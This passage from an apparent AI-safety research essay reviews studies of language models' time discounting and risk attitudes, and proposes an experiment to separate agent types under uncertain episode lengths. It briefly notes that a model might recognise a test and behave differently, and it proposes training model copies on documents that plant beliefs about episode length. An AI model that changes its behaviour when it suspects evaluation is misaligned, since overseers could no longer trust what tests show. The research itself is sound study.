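Several studies have asked language models to choose between money now and more money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered $1,000 immediately or another amount, up to $30,000, after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the delayed amount that each model valued the same as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, so the far future keeps a lot of weight. Larger models fitted such a curve better. An agent unsure of its chance of ending at each step also discounts hyperbolically, but so do people, and the models may have learned this from human writing.

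Studies of how language models discount the future have produced conflicting results. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates 3 to 8 times lower than human ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't follow a sensible discounting pattern. Newer models may be more patient, but a preference that changes this much between studies may not be a stable trait.

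Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models an investment problem with a deadline. They could take $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the outcome was to be judged after one to five years, the larger sum would arrive too late to count. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answer depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, got 95% to 100% right, and the smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. The best models can therefore take a known horizon into account, but this problem didn't test whether they can handle an uncertain one.

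*Utility Engineering* also compared how much a model valued a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average value of the gamble's possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, which therefore look more like expected-utility maximizers. For ordinary probabilities, this supports one premise of the horizon argument, but a model could handle a coin toss well and still treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero.

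Another finding in the same paper points the other way. A logarithm was often a very good fit for how a model's utility grew with the quantity of some good, which means that each doubling added about the same amount of utility. If an agent valued its total reward like this, then by investing it would lose 0.92 units of utility in a short episode, where its total would be 4 instead of 10, and gain 0.69 in a long one, where its total would double. It would invest only if the chance of a long episode were above about 57%. Making the long episode longer wouldn't lower that threshold, because investing would still only double the total. Logarithmic utility therefore removes the effect here even though it has no upper limit, whereas square-root utility doesn't. But the goods in the paper were things like human lives, and nobody has shown that a model values its own reward in this way.

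### A test that would separate the positions

The replies to the horizon argument predict different behaviour, so an experiment could tell them apart. It would keep the short branch at ten steps and the investment unchanged, while making the long branch longer and proportionally less likely, so that its probability times its length stays at 100 steps. The expected gain from investing would then stay at about 94.

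| Agent | 1% chance of 10,000 steps | 0.01% chance of a million steps | One-in-a-million chance of 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximizer | Invests | Invests | Invests |
| Bounded utility, k = 10,000 | Invests | Keeps earning | Keeps earning |
| Ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 | Invests | Keeps earning | Keeps earning |
| Ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 | Invests | Invests | Keeps earning |
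| Maximizes average reward per step | Keeps earning | Keeps earning | Keeps earning |
| Counts only the next ten steps | Keeps earning | Keeps earning | Keeps earning |

Two pairs of agents in the table give identical answers, so the test needs more questions to tell them apart. If every reward is made 10,000 times smaller, the agent with a ceiling on utility is so far below it that it invests in all three cases, while the agent that ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 answers as before. For the other pair, if the chance of a long episode is raised to 50%, the agent that cares about its average invests and the one with a ten-step window still doesn't.

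An agent may also doubt the stated odds. In each of the three cases, the stated chance is about 17 times the break-even probability, so an expected-value maximizer that thought the chance was overstated by more than that factor wouldn't invest in any of them. At a stated chance of 30% it would invest, while the agent that cares about its average still wouldn't. Offering a one-in-a-billion chance of 10,000 steps would identify the length-neutral agent that adds up raw totals with equal weights, because that agent would invest and an expected-value maximizer wouldn't.

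Developers could easily put these questions to a language model as written puzzles, but its answers about an imaginary agent may not match what it does in its own episodes. Running them for real would add an average of only about 100 steps per trial, but developers would have to be able to honour the offer if the long branch came up, and few could run a single episode of 100 million steps. A model might also suspect that the offer was a test. Developers could get around this by borrowing the method of Højmark and colleagues, using documents to teach one copy of a model that its episodes always last ten steps and another copy that one in a hundred lasts 10,000. They would then offer both copies the same investment without mentioning length.

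None of these studies includes such a test. Payne and Alloui-Cros vary the stated chance of ending, but the expected length of the game changes with it, so we can't tell whether a model is responding to the probabilities or to the stakes. Their games also never involve a tiny chance of a very long future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ask about an investment whose deadline is certain. For a first test, it would be enough to make that deadline uncertain, using the three sets of odds in the table.
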